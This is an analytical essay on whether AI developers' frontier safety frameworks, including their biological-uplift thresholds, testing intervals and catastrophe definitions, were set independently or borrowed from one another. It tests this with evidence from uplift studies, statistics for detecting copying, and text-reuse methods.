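Anthropic had some evidence of its own from tests of Claude 2 by its staff and outside experts. The model sometimes gave information that was hard to get elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk. Anthropic concluded that the next generation of models might be dangerous. The tests could have given Anthropic reason to set a threshold soon, but they probably did not determine where it should be, because Anthropic wrote in the same document that it had not yet worked out its biological threat models (detailed accounts of how an attack would happen) with biosecurity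 experts.

OpenAI's case is less clear. It published its own uplift study on January 31, 2024, less than two months after its framework. Recruiting and vetting a hundred participants takes time, so OpenAI may have had early results while it was still drafting the framework. But it presented the study as following from the framework, which suggests the threshold came first.

### The controlled studies

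Three later studies included the comparison group that the MIT exercise lacked. The RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), appeared in the same month as OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory, which it describes as the largest of its kind.

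| Study | Published | Models tested | People and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | June 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and others | Three groups of three or four non-scientists, one hour of questions | No comparison group |
| Mouton and colleagues | January 2024 | Two unnamed models of summer 2023 | 15 teams, 12 of them in the main comparison, each writing an attack plan over seven weeks | Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale (p = 0.64) |
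| OpenAI | January 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biology experts and 50 students, written tasks in sessions of up to five hours | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Hong and colleagues | February 2026 | The leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% with models and 6.6% with the internet alone completed the core tasks (p = 0.759) |

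The two studies of January 2024 measured planning and written knowledge, not laboratory work. In RAND's exercise, the judges found no team's plan workable, and a team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last, although both had a model. The team with the best plan knew language models well but had no background in biology, and it relied mainly on published scientific papers.

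In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more than the students. But only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the two gains aren't comparable. OpenAI also said it didn't know how large a gain would be meaningful.

The early measurements gave no particular reason to single out novices. If anything, they were weak evidence for focusing on experts. A developer that based its threshold on novices in 2023 or 2024 must have had some other reason.

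### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested something much closer to what the thresholds describe. Their participants had almost no laboratory experience and received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

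Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The models did seem to help with some of the work, such as cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

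The trial turned out much less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With so few people finishing at all, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. We can turn this into a likelihood ratio. If models made no difference, a trial run to the usual standard would find no significant effect about 95% of the time. The bare fact of a non-significant result therefore favors "no effect" over "doubled odds" by

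$$\frac{0.95}{1 - 0.36} \approx 1.5,$$

and over "tripled odds" by $0.95/0.27$, or about 3.5. Someone who had strong reasons to expect a doubling should barely change their mind. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since later models and better tools could help more.

The trial shows why a study needs two dates, one for when its results were published and one for when companies could first have learned them. It was published on February 18, 2026, but its last session was on August 22, 2025. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum could have heard the result months before the public, because the Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the Forum had announced its "emerging consensus" on the non-expert threshold on May 12, 2025, six weeks before the first session, so the threshold came before any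 evidence from the trial.

Smaller laboratory tests came before that. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, reported that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July 2024 how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks. Results from the project could have reached OpenAI before it revised its framework in April 2025, so the project belongs on an assessor's list. According to Hong and colleagues, though, earlier hands-on studies were rare and either short or very small, with at most ten participants.

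The group of frameworks from around February 2025 did not come out soon after any of these studies. The companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish before the next summit, in Paris that month, better explains the timing. It doesn't explain why the thresholds were alike, because the promise left each company to choose its own.

### Good reasons for an early threshold

A threshold that predates the trials cannot have been based on their results, but the developer could still have had other grounds for it, such as a threat model, expert advice or caution.

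People can conclude from a simple threat model, without a laboratory trial, that a threshold should focus on novices. Suppose that $N$ people have a certain level of training, and that an AI model raises the share of them who could make a weapon from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The number of capable people then rises by $N(p_1 - p_0)$. In an invented example, the share rises from 50% to 60% among 10,000 experts and from zero to 0.1% among 10 million people with a basic science education. That adds 1,000 capable experts and 10,000 capable novices. Soice and colleagues made an argument of this kind in June 2023, when they warned that chatbots could greatly increase the number of people able to kill on a huge scale.

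But the answer depends on the guesses. If the novices' share rose to only 0.005%, the model would add 500 of them, and experts would be the bigger worry. Mouton and colleagues give one reason to expect a low figure, which is that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over fifty years used a biological weapon. (That is about 0.02%; their report misprints it as 0.0001%.) Yet such attacks may be rare because few people want to use these weapons, or because many would but lack the skill. Careful teams working alone could have disagreed about this, so their agreement on novices is a little more informative than if the arithmetic had forced it.

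The developers mention expert opinion more than any other source. The Forum's consensus came from expert discussions, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, for "substantial advice and collaboration" on its first policy. Consulting experts is a reasonable way to set a threshold when there is little data, but it can also give several companies a common source.

Early timing does little to separate independent reasoning from imitation. A developer that published later would have done so without trial evidence whether it reasoned from a threat model or copied an earlier framework, so the timing is about equally likely under either explanation. Timing is more informative about the first developer to publish, which had no earlier framework to copy.

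Caution can even justify committing to a threshold that one expects to revise. Holden Karnofsky made this case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer will either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. He argued that people can agree on such a promise while disagreeing about whether or when the ability will arrive. A skeptic who signs gives up little if the danger never comes. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. Karnofsky accepted that the first commitments would be rough, and wanted developers to improve them with practice.

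Anthropic had reasoned similarly in 2023, comparing its system to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the next level of danger and promised to define the level above that before training a model that reached the next level.

The main risk is that a provisional threshold becomes permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Herding increases the risk of acting too early, because the earliest thresholds, which others could copy, were set with the least evidence. Karnofsky's argument gives every developer a reason to adopt some threshold early, but no reason to adopt the one its competitor chose. I think he is right about acting early, because safeguards take a long time, but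 an official should treat agreement among provisional thresholds as agreement among informed guesses.

### Whether the thresholds moved when evidence arrived

How a developer treats its threshold after setting it is a better test of independence than the date it was set. A developer that assessed the risk itself should be willing to change the threshold, or at least its stated reasons, when relevant evidence arrives, whereas one that copied has no reasoning of its own to revise.

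It is hard to decide which evidence is relevant. Most uplift studies show whether a model has crossed a threshold but provide little evidence about where the threshold should be, just as a speed camera shows whether a car is going faster than 30 miles an hour but not whether the limit should be 30, which accident records help to show. If a model that greatly helps novices make biological weapons would be dangerous, a trial finding that the models of 2025 gave novices little help doesn't change that. A threshold left unchanged after such a trial may simply be a sound definition of danger.

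Developers have responded to evidence about whether their models have reached a threshold. METR notes that OpenAI reported its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help. The companies changed how they classified their models without changing their definition of danger.

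The Hong trial did not lead Anthropic to relax its safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still describes an attacker with a basic technical background and a model that can "significantly help", and it promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards. This is reasonable given how little the trial could detect. Anthropic did narrow the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, where version 2.2 had also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. But the trial gave no reason for that change, so the change isn't a sign that Anthropic was responding to it.

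OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Under its first framework, it rated two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as Medium risk because they could help experts plan known biological threats. The 2025 version has only the High and Critical levels, and neither covers that kind of help. OpenAI dropped the tier about experts after its study had found the larger gain among experts. If the study had been conclusive, this would be a reason to doubt that OpenAI adjusts its thresholds to the evidence. But the study was inconclusive, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that experts need little help with known threats.

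An assessor should write down beforehand which findings ought to move a threshold, and in which direction, to avoid explaining every revision after the fact. Proof that models help trained biologists far more than novices should lead developers to add or strengthen a tier for experts. Proof that would-be attackers usually fail because they can't get materials, not because they lack skill, should shift developers' attention to whether models help with acquiring them. A reliable measure of how many more successful attacks result from a given amount of uplift should lead developers to replace words like "significantly" with a number. Developers that assess the risk themselves can be expected to respond to such findings with their own reasons, while imitators can be expected to wait for someone else to move. None of the four studies supplies such a finding, so the near absence of change in the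 non-expert threshold is poor evidence of herding.

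## Identical arbitrary numbers

A developer that wrote its threshold before the trials may still have copied it from someone else rather than reasoned its way there. Small, arbitrary details can help distinguish the two. Suppose Arden and Bexley both set a threshold for novices and promise to test their models again every eleven weeks. Two careful teams could agree on novices without ever being in contact, because there are good reasons to worry about them, but there is no good reason to prefer eleven weeks to ten or twelve. Bexley would probably have kept the eleven if it copied Arden's framework, and would probably have picked another number if it worked alone.

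Eleven weeks is an arbitrary choice, so sharing it is stronger evidence of copying than sharing a concern with novices. A likelihood ratio measures the difference. In an invented example, a copier keeps any given detail 80% of the time, while independent teams choose novices 70% of the time and eleven weeks 5% of the time. The shared concern with novices is then about 1.1 times as likely under copying as under independent work (0.80/0.70), and the shared eleven weeks is 16 times as likely (0.80/0.05).

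### Shared wrong answers

Examiners reason the same way when they look for students who copy. Two students who know a subject will share many right answers, but their knowledge won't lead them to the same wrong ones. Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, studied a science course at an American university after students reported cheating in a midterm. The exam had 50 questions with four options each. The average pair shared 2.34 wrong answers, and students who sat next to each other shared about 1.1 more.

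Neighbours also shared about 1.2 extra right answers, but this is much weaker evidence. Two unconnected students who each get 80% of 50 questions right will share about $50 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 32$ right answers, so one more is hard to notice. Levitt and Lin found that matching right answers added little once they had looked at the matching wrong ones.

They also had to rule out that neighbours shared wrong answers because they were friends who studied together. At the final exam, students chose their seats as usual, and the staff then moved them to random ones. Students who had chosen to sit together did not share unusually many wrong answers, although a few pairs did share unusually many right ones. Developers who have read the same studies are much like friends who studied together, so we should expect them to agree on the main idea but not on the arbitrary details, unless a study contains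 the number.

The best-known measure comes from two chemists at McGill University, David Harpp and Jim Hogan. According to the McGill Reporter's *Do you know where your cheaters are?*, Harpp thought that repeated matches on wrong answers "light up like a neon sign", especially if the students sat close together. The measure divides the shared errors by the disagreements:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{questions where both gave the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions where their answers differed}}.$$

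Harpp, Hogan and a colleague reported in 1996 that a value of about 1.0 or more was a powerful sign of cheating if there were roughly 30 or more questions, a class average below 80%, and at least six shared errors.

Nelson (2006), in *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams*, tried the cut-off on other exams and got worse results. In one exam, more than three thousand students formed almost five million pairs. Forty pairs scored 1.0 or more, but only two of those pairs had taken the exam at the same venue, so nearly all were false alarms. In another exam, two brothers in adjacent seats had an extreme value, sharing 26 wrong answers and differing on a single question. Nelson advised against relying on the index but thought values as high as theirs probably do indicate cheating.

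Nobody can apply the 1.0 cut-off to safety frameworks, because they don't contain thirty comparable arbitrary details. The index is still a useful model in that it counts differences as well as matches. Nelson's false alarms matter even more here, because they came from comparing a huge number of pairs.

### Google DeepMind's six and NAVER's six

The frameworks' clearest match on an arbitrary number is in how often developers test. Developers can't run all their dangerous-capability tests every day, so they need a rule for when a model has changed enough to test again. Several measure this change by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation as before and its training methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown sixfold.

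In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), published on May 17, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). On June 17, the Korean internet company NAVER published its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), under which it would test its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

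| Developer | Date | Growth that calls for new tests | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times the effective compute | 3 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | As often as needed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| NAVER | June 2024 | 6 times the performance | 3 months |

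The three-month interval is weak evidence, because Anthropic already used it in 2023 and companies do many things quarterly. The sixfold multiple is more distinctive. When METR compared the rules of the three larger developers in August 2024, OpenAI's required tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, that would mean six, three and two rounds of tests respectively, so the differences aren't trivial. Since three teams that knew the subject well chose different multiples, the subject evidently doesn't dictate the number.

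Google DeepMind also gives no reason for testing at a sixfold rise rather than a fourfold or eightfold one. It says only, in a footnote, that a sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. We would expect this if developers enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, since computation then grows with the square of the model's size and $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

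The number six has a function in Google DeepMind's framework. The company planned warning tests that a model would pass at least a sixfold increase before reaching a dangerous capability level, so that it couldn't reach that level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. NAVER uses the same number but has no such safety margin.

NAVER's unit is also odd. A sixfold rise in performance is hard to define, since a model that answers 40% of questions correctly can't go on to answer 240%. The phrase makes more sense next to Google DeepMind's footnote, which defines effective compute as "a measure of the performance" of a model. Someone summarising Google DeepMind's rule for general readers could easily turn six times the effective compute into six times the performance. NAVER also says that the amount of computing can indicate capability, which fits this reading.

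NAVER doesn't credit anyone for the rule. The copy of its 2024 framework now in circulation is a reissue, because it mentions an AI Safety Center that NAVER set up in March 2026. But NAVER had the rule from the start, since it promised in a June 17, 2024 press release to do assessments every three months and an extra one if capabilities grew more than sixfold.

NAVER most likely took the six from Google DeepMind. A month is enough time to add one rule to a draft, even if it is short for writing a framework. The main alternative is a common source. Google DeepMind's first footnote cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and British government guidance, and thanks METR for its expertise. If an adviser or an earlier text had suggested a factor of six to both companies, their numbers would also match. An assessor should therefore search everything published before May 2024 for a sixfold figure. Anthropic's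 2023 policy is a good place to start, since it also has a safety buffer between its tests and the danger level.

A testing interval determines when a developer tests its models, whereas a capability threshold determines what the developer has to find before it strengthens its safeguards. The matching intervals are therefore some evidence that Google DeepMind influenced NAVER, but no evidence that anyone copied the non-expert biological threshold. NAVER did not adopt Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. It sorted AI systems by whether they had a general or special purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails, and it had no threshold based on uplift.

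Harpp and Hogan's index would miss this kind of selective borrowing. The two frameworks differ on nearly everything except the interval, so their ratio of matches to differences would be far below 1.0. The index works best on wholesale copying, but a developer has good reason to borrow only the parts it finds hardest to write.

NAVER has since dropped the rule. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on July 7, has neither the three months nor the sixfold rise. NAVER rewrote the whole framework around the services it offers, many of which combine several models, and a rule about the growth of a single model had no obvious place there. A developer that had worked out the sixfold figure for itself might well have dropped it too, so the change is little evidence that NAVER lacked its own reasons for the rule.

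In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind and NAVER, two developers in different countries, had the same sixfold testing interval. If NAVER took the number from Google DeepMind, the match is weak evidence of an emerging industry standard, because only one company had chosen the number. That company had called its framework "exploratory" and given no reason for the choice. An official setting a legal testing interval would do better to ask how quickly dangerous capabilities have appeared between rounds of tests.

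### How strong the match is

A calculation with invented inputs gives a sense of the strength of this evidence. Suppose a developer working alone would choose a three-month interval with probability 40% and a sixfold rise with probability 10%. If it makes the two choices separately, it will match Google DeepMind on both with probability $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. Suppose also that a developer that copied the testing rule would keep both numbers 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

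$$\frac{0.80}{0.04} = 20.$$

If someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that NAVER borrowed the rule, their odds were 1 to 9. The match raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%.

The answer depends on how unusual the numbers are. Someone who thinks every company uses three months should leave that number out, and the ratio falls to $0.80/0.10 = 8$. If both companies had chosen a doubling, and 40% of independent developers would do the same, the ratio for both numbers together would be $0.80/0.16 = 5$. An assessor can't look these percentages up, and three earlier frameworks are too few to estimate them from, so it is better to try a range of values and see whether the conclusion holds.

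The ratio of 20 leads to a sound conclusion only if the starting odds are right, and they depend on how the assessor found the match. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, which makes

$$\frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 66$$

pairs. If all twelve had worked independently and each pair had a 4% chance of matching on both numbers, we should expect $66 \times 0.04$, or about 2.6, matches by chance. The probability of at least one would be roughly $1 - 0.96^{66}$, or 93%. The bare news that two of the twelve frameworks share both numbers is therefore almost worthless as evidence of copying, since it would very probably have happened anyway.

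Searching leaves the ratio for any particular pair at 20, but it means starting from much lower odds. Suppose that copying really took place in one of the 66 pairs, and that the assessor has no idea which. The search will find that pair 80% of the time, and it will also turn up about $65 \times 0.04 = 2.6$ matches that are pure coincidence. The chance that any given match is the real one is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 2.6} \approx 0.24,$$

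or 24%. An assessor who already had some reason to suspect the pair, such as an employee who had moved from one company to the other, might have started with a one-in-four chance of copying. The same match would then bring the probability to 87%.

Testing organisations deal with this by requiring matches to be much less likely by chance when they compare many people. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) describes the practice at the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that runs large exams. The Service uses an index of unusual agreement on wrong answers and bases the cut-off on the Bonferroni inequality. The simplest way to apply the inequality is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk below 5% across 66 pairs, an assessor would flag only matches with a chance probability below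 $0.05/66$, or about 1 in 1,300. The match on six and three months, at 1 in 25, would be far too likely to flag. But such a strict rule also misses a lot of real copying.

NAVER's match is stronger evidence of copying than a search through all 66 pairs of frameworks would suggest. Anterola and colleagues report METR's count that only nine of the twelve frameworks set a testing frequency, which leaves 36 pairs. NAVER also had little to copy from in June 2024. METR counted only three detailed frameworks from large developers that summer, so comparing NAVER's with each of them takes three comparisons. If each comparison has a 4% chance of producing a match, we should expect 0.12 chance matches, not the 2.6 expected from 66 pairs. An assessor who decides in advance to compare a new framework only with earlier ones has a much better test than one who compares every pair.

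A mismatch is also evidence. With the same inputs, two independent developers fail to match on both numbers 96% of the time, and a copier fails to match its source 20% of the time, so a mismatch is $0.96/0.20$, or 4.8, times as probable if the developers worked independently. Google DeepMind cited both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, so its staff very likely knew that the others had chosen 4 and 2, but they still wrote 6. That is some evidence that they chose the interval independently, although a copier could also change a number to hide the borrowing.

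The thresholds contained few numbers in 2024. In METR's extracts, Google DeepMind set a threshold at a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress, Anthropic at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks for autonomous models, and OpenAI at a model that more than halves the time for important steps in a cyberattack. These figures measure different things, so we can infer little about independence from the fact that they don't match. But without a match, the best numerical evidence of borrowing comes from the testing rules rather than the thresholds, which are what an official most wants to judge.

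### Round numbers and familiar scales

Some numbers in a framework are less unusual than a six. People like round numbers, and professions have customary scales, so two authors can make the same choice without any contact. Matching wrong answers in exams present the same problem, because some wrong answers tempt many students. Levitt and Lin allowed for this by estimating how likely each student was to choose each option on each question, and counting only the matches beyond what those estimates predicted. For frameworks, an assessor should ask how many unconnected authors would have picked the same figure, and give the match less weight the more there are.

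Definitions of catastrophe are a good test for herding. In September 2023, Anthropic gave as examples "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Three months later, OpenAI used the same dollar figure but referred to severe harm or death for "many individuals", without giving a number. In April 2025, OpenAI set the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. By then the two definitions were nearly the same.

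A match on one figure alone is weak evidence of copying. People who rank disasters usually think in powers of ten, so an author who wants a high bar has only a few candidates, perhaps tens of billions, hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. A match on both figures is stronger evidence. Thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars imply something like $100 million per death, and nothing about AI risk requires that ratio. But the two choices aren't independent, because an author who sets one figure high will tend to set the other high too. If the chance of an accidental match on both is one in eight, and a copier would again keep both 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of copying is 6.4.

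The sequence makes simple copying less likely for OpenAI's 2023 version. Someone copying Anthropic's sentence would have had no obvious reason to keep the dollar figure but replace "thousands" with "many". OpenAI may have borrowed both figures later, or both firms may have picked up wording common among people who worked on catastrophic risk. In 2025 OpenAI said it set a high bar to give the most severe risks the attention they deserve, which is a reason to choose a large number but not this particular one.

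The names of risk levels are even weaker evidence of copying. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Microsoft's 2025 framework also has levels called High and Critical. The standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws uses the same four words, so anyone who has worked in computer security will recognise them. If half of all independent authors with that background would choose these words, and a copier would keep them 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. Two frameworks can also use the same label for different thresholds.

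Some developers name the source of their scale, which makes similarities easier to explain. Anthropic said that it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind stated roughly which of RAND's security levels corresponds to each of its own. If another developer had also used RAND's levels, the shared source would be an innocent explanation for the similarity, and anyone could check it. A missing credit does not prove copying, since corporate policies seldom have full references, but without one the assessor has to rely on probabilities.

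### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anterola and colleagues report that two American laws on frontier AI, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both define a catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because someone who started from the dangers of AI could just as well have chosen 20 people or 100, and half a billion dollars or five billion. Legislators and their staff read bills from other states, and similar wording can make a law easier for companies to follow.

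The match can't show which state took the figures from the other, or whether both took them from an earlier bill. But legislatures publish dated versions of their bills, so an assessor can find the first version of each bill that contains both figures and then look for older bills with the same pair. The date a governor signed a law is a poor guide, because lawmakers can rewrite a definition shortly before the signing or even after it.

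The developers' own definitions did not come from these laws. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023, and their figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is more than a hundred times the laws' $1 billion. The laws' ratio of $1 billion to 50 people works out to $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, about a fifth of what the companies' figures imply.

The laws could now make frameworks more alike, because developers who write frameworks to comply with California's law have good reason to repeat its definition. An assessor who finds "50 people or one billion dollars" in several new frameworks should therefore attribute the match to the statute. The match would not show that the developers had copied each other, or that each had thought about how much harm is too much.

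The exam researchers faced a similar limit, because a suspicious pattern of answers does not show how it arose. Linacre (1992) warned in *Catching Copiers* that "statistical evidence cannot prove copying" and wanted a non-statistical investigation as well. In Levitt and Lin's case, the professor sent the dean the names of the twelve most suspicious students, and four confessed, according to CBS News. Developers rarely admit to borrowing a number, but the surrounding text may show where it came from.

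## Copied wording

An unusual phrase can be better evidence of contact than a number, because several words have to match in the same order. Suppose Arden's framework warns of "a patient amateur with a rented bench", and Bexley's uses the same seven words six months later. Bexley's drafters almost certainly read Arden's text, unless both companies took the phrase from someone else. If both had written "biological weapon", an assessor would learn nothing from the match, because there is hardly any other way to say it.

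An assessor can search for telling phrases in five steps:

1. Collect every dated version of each framework, including minor revisions.
2. Remove standard technical terms and anything that a law tells developers to write.
3. Find the sequences of words that two frameworks share, allowing for small changes in the middle.
4. Give a sequence more weight the rarer it is in earlier texts on the same subject.
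5. Read each remaining match in context, to see what each developer used the words for.

The fourth step matters most, and an invented example shows why. An assessor gathers 1,000 documents about cyberattacks, all older than the first safety framework. The phrase "critical infrastructure" occurs in 400 of them, and some longer phrase in only one. Suppose that a developer working from another's text keeps any given phrase 20% of the time, and otherwise writes like everyone else. The likelihood ratios in favor of borrowing are

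$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.4} = 1.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.001}{0.001} \approx 200.$$

The comparison documents have to come from the same field as the frameworks, because a term like "zero-day" (a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about) is rare in newspapers but common in security reports. The documents also have to be older than the frameworks. Otherwise, a phrase that spread from one framework into general use would look as if it had already been common.

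### Text reuse in legislation

Political scientists have used this approach to find out where laws come from. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, compared the sections of every bill in the US Congress of 2009 and 2010. Checking each section against every other would have taken 7.2 billion comparisons. They kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences and ignored sequences that occurred more than 100 times, which left about 1.6 million pairs.

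They scored these pairs with a method that biologists developed for matching genetic sequences. It scores only the best-matching stretch of the two texts. Each matching character adds 2 points, each mismatch subtracts 1, and each gap subtracts 5 points plus half a point for every character in it. Two passages can therefore match well even if someone has added a clause to one of them.

Two bills can score high without sharing a policy idea, so three people read 3,400 of the stronger matches. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea. The largest group was boilerplate, such as routine requirements to write reports. The researchers then trained a program to filter out the boilerplate and chose a cut-off score of 1,046. In tests, the method caught 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches it picked out were real. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the filter had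 missed.

With a better filter, they found that 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills had become law. About a quarter of the 204 had Republican sponsors, although every Republican opposed the reform.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied the same scoring method to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures. They did not sort matches into boilerplate and policy. They reduced the score of any match whose words resembled those of other matches:

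$$S^* = S\,(1 - \bar{c}).$$

Here $S$ is the original score and $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the words of this match and those of 1,000 other matches picked at random. A match that scores 100 drops to 40 if its average similarity is 0.6, but only to 90 if it is 0.1. This adjustment saves a great deal of reading, and it suits frameworks, where it is often unclear whether a phrase is a standard term or an author's own.

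Linder and colleagues checked their scores in three ways. Pairs of bills with high scores usually appeared in the same subject table of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Total scores were about 46% higher for pairs of states in which earlier research had found that one often followed the other's policies. The highest scores were more common between bills whose sponsors had similar politics. But a cut-off high enough to give reliable matches missed nearly all the pairs of bills on the same subject. So although a strong match is good evidence that two policies are similar, the lack of one is very little evidence that they differ.

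No shared passage in the safety frameworks would meet these cut-offs. At 2 points per character, a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 85 words. A five-word phrase that Anthropic and Microsoft share, "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", scores only 82. Congress produced too many bills for anyone to consider every five-word match, but twelve frameworks make only 66 pairs, so an assessor can check short phrases and rely on their rarity.

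Corporate codes of ethics are closer to safety frameworks than bills are, because companies write them about themselves. In 2009 Margaret Forster, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a comparison of the codes of S&P 500 companies and a separate sample of small firms. Their data are in Notre Dame's *Code of Ethics Data*. They found many identical sentences and a few codes that were essentially the same throughout, although the American securities regulator had said that codes should differ from company to company. They thought that legal statements often have to repeat each other, but that statements of values should be more original. In safety frameworks, too, a repeated legal definition matters much less than a repeated sentence about how much help to a novice is too much.

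### Microsoft's phrases

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs. The Microsoft framework shares distinctive phrases with all three.

Anthropic's policy names cyber operations as a capability to investigate and gives three examples: discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware, and orchestrating network intrusions that are hard to detect. Microsoft's High level for cyberattacks gives the first two in the same order and the same words. Any security specialist might mention malware, but "novel" adds little to "zero-day exploit chains", since a zero-day flaw is new by definition. Two authors working independently are unlikely to have both added that word and then chosen the same next example.

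Anthropic's list seems to date from its policy of October 15, 2024, four months before Microsoft's framework. But METR's comparison, dated March 2025, quotes the list from a later version, which already had the CBRN-4 tier that Anthropic added on March 31. An assessor who relied on that quotation couldn't rule out that Anthropic had taken the words from Microsoft, but could settle the question by checking the October policy.

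Microsoft's match with OpenAI is easier to date. Under OpenAI's framework of December 2023, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, told nothing but the goal, it could "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Microsoft's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to "develop and execute novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". The longest exact match, "against hardened targets", is only three words and could be a coincidence, because security specialists often speak of hardening a system. The similarity of the whole clause is harder to explain as coincidence, especially since both companies use it for their Critical level.

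Microsoft and OpenAI also share seven consecutive words in their Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, which both cover helping an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat". For automated AI research, the top level in Google DeepMind's second framework is a model that "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost". Microsoft's Critical level uses the first nine of those words, then ends with "fraction of human labor costs". METR quoted both versions in March 2025. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, may contain an earlier form of the sentence.

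These matches make it very likely that Microsoft's drafters consulted the other developers' wording. They may not have opened every document, because they could have found OpenAI's phrases in a comparison METR published in August 2024, though that comparison came out too early to include Anthropic's list. The matches are much weaker evidence of herding, because a careful team would read the existing frameworks before writing its own, and a team that draws on three sources has at least had to choose between them.

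### Magic and Anthropic

Publication dates can mislead readers about who borrowed from whom, as the match between Anthropic and Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, shows. One of Magic's thresholds is a model that brings about "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The two share seven words in a row, and few people outside AI companies would write "the rate of effective scaling".

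Magic probably published its sentence first. METR cited Magic's policy in a footnote in August 2024, two months before Anthropic published the thresholds that include its own sentence. The policy therefore existed by August, but Magic may have added the sentence later, since a company can edit a web page without changing the date. An archived copy from that summer would show whether the sentence was already there.

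Even a confirmed date wouldn't show that Anthropic copied Magic. Anthropic had measured models by effective compute since 2023, so Magic's sentence uses a term that Anthropic had already made familiar. Anthropic could have written its own sentence months before October and shown drafts to outsiders. Both companies might have gotten the phrase from an adviser or a shared template, such as the one METR has offered for safety frameworks.

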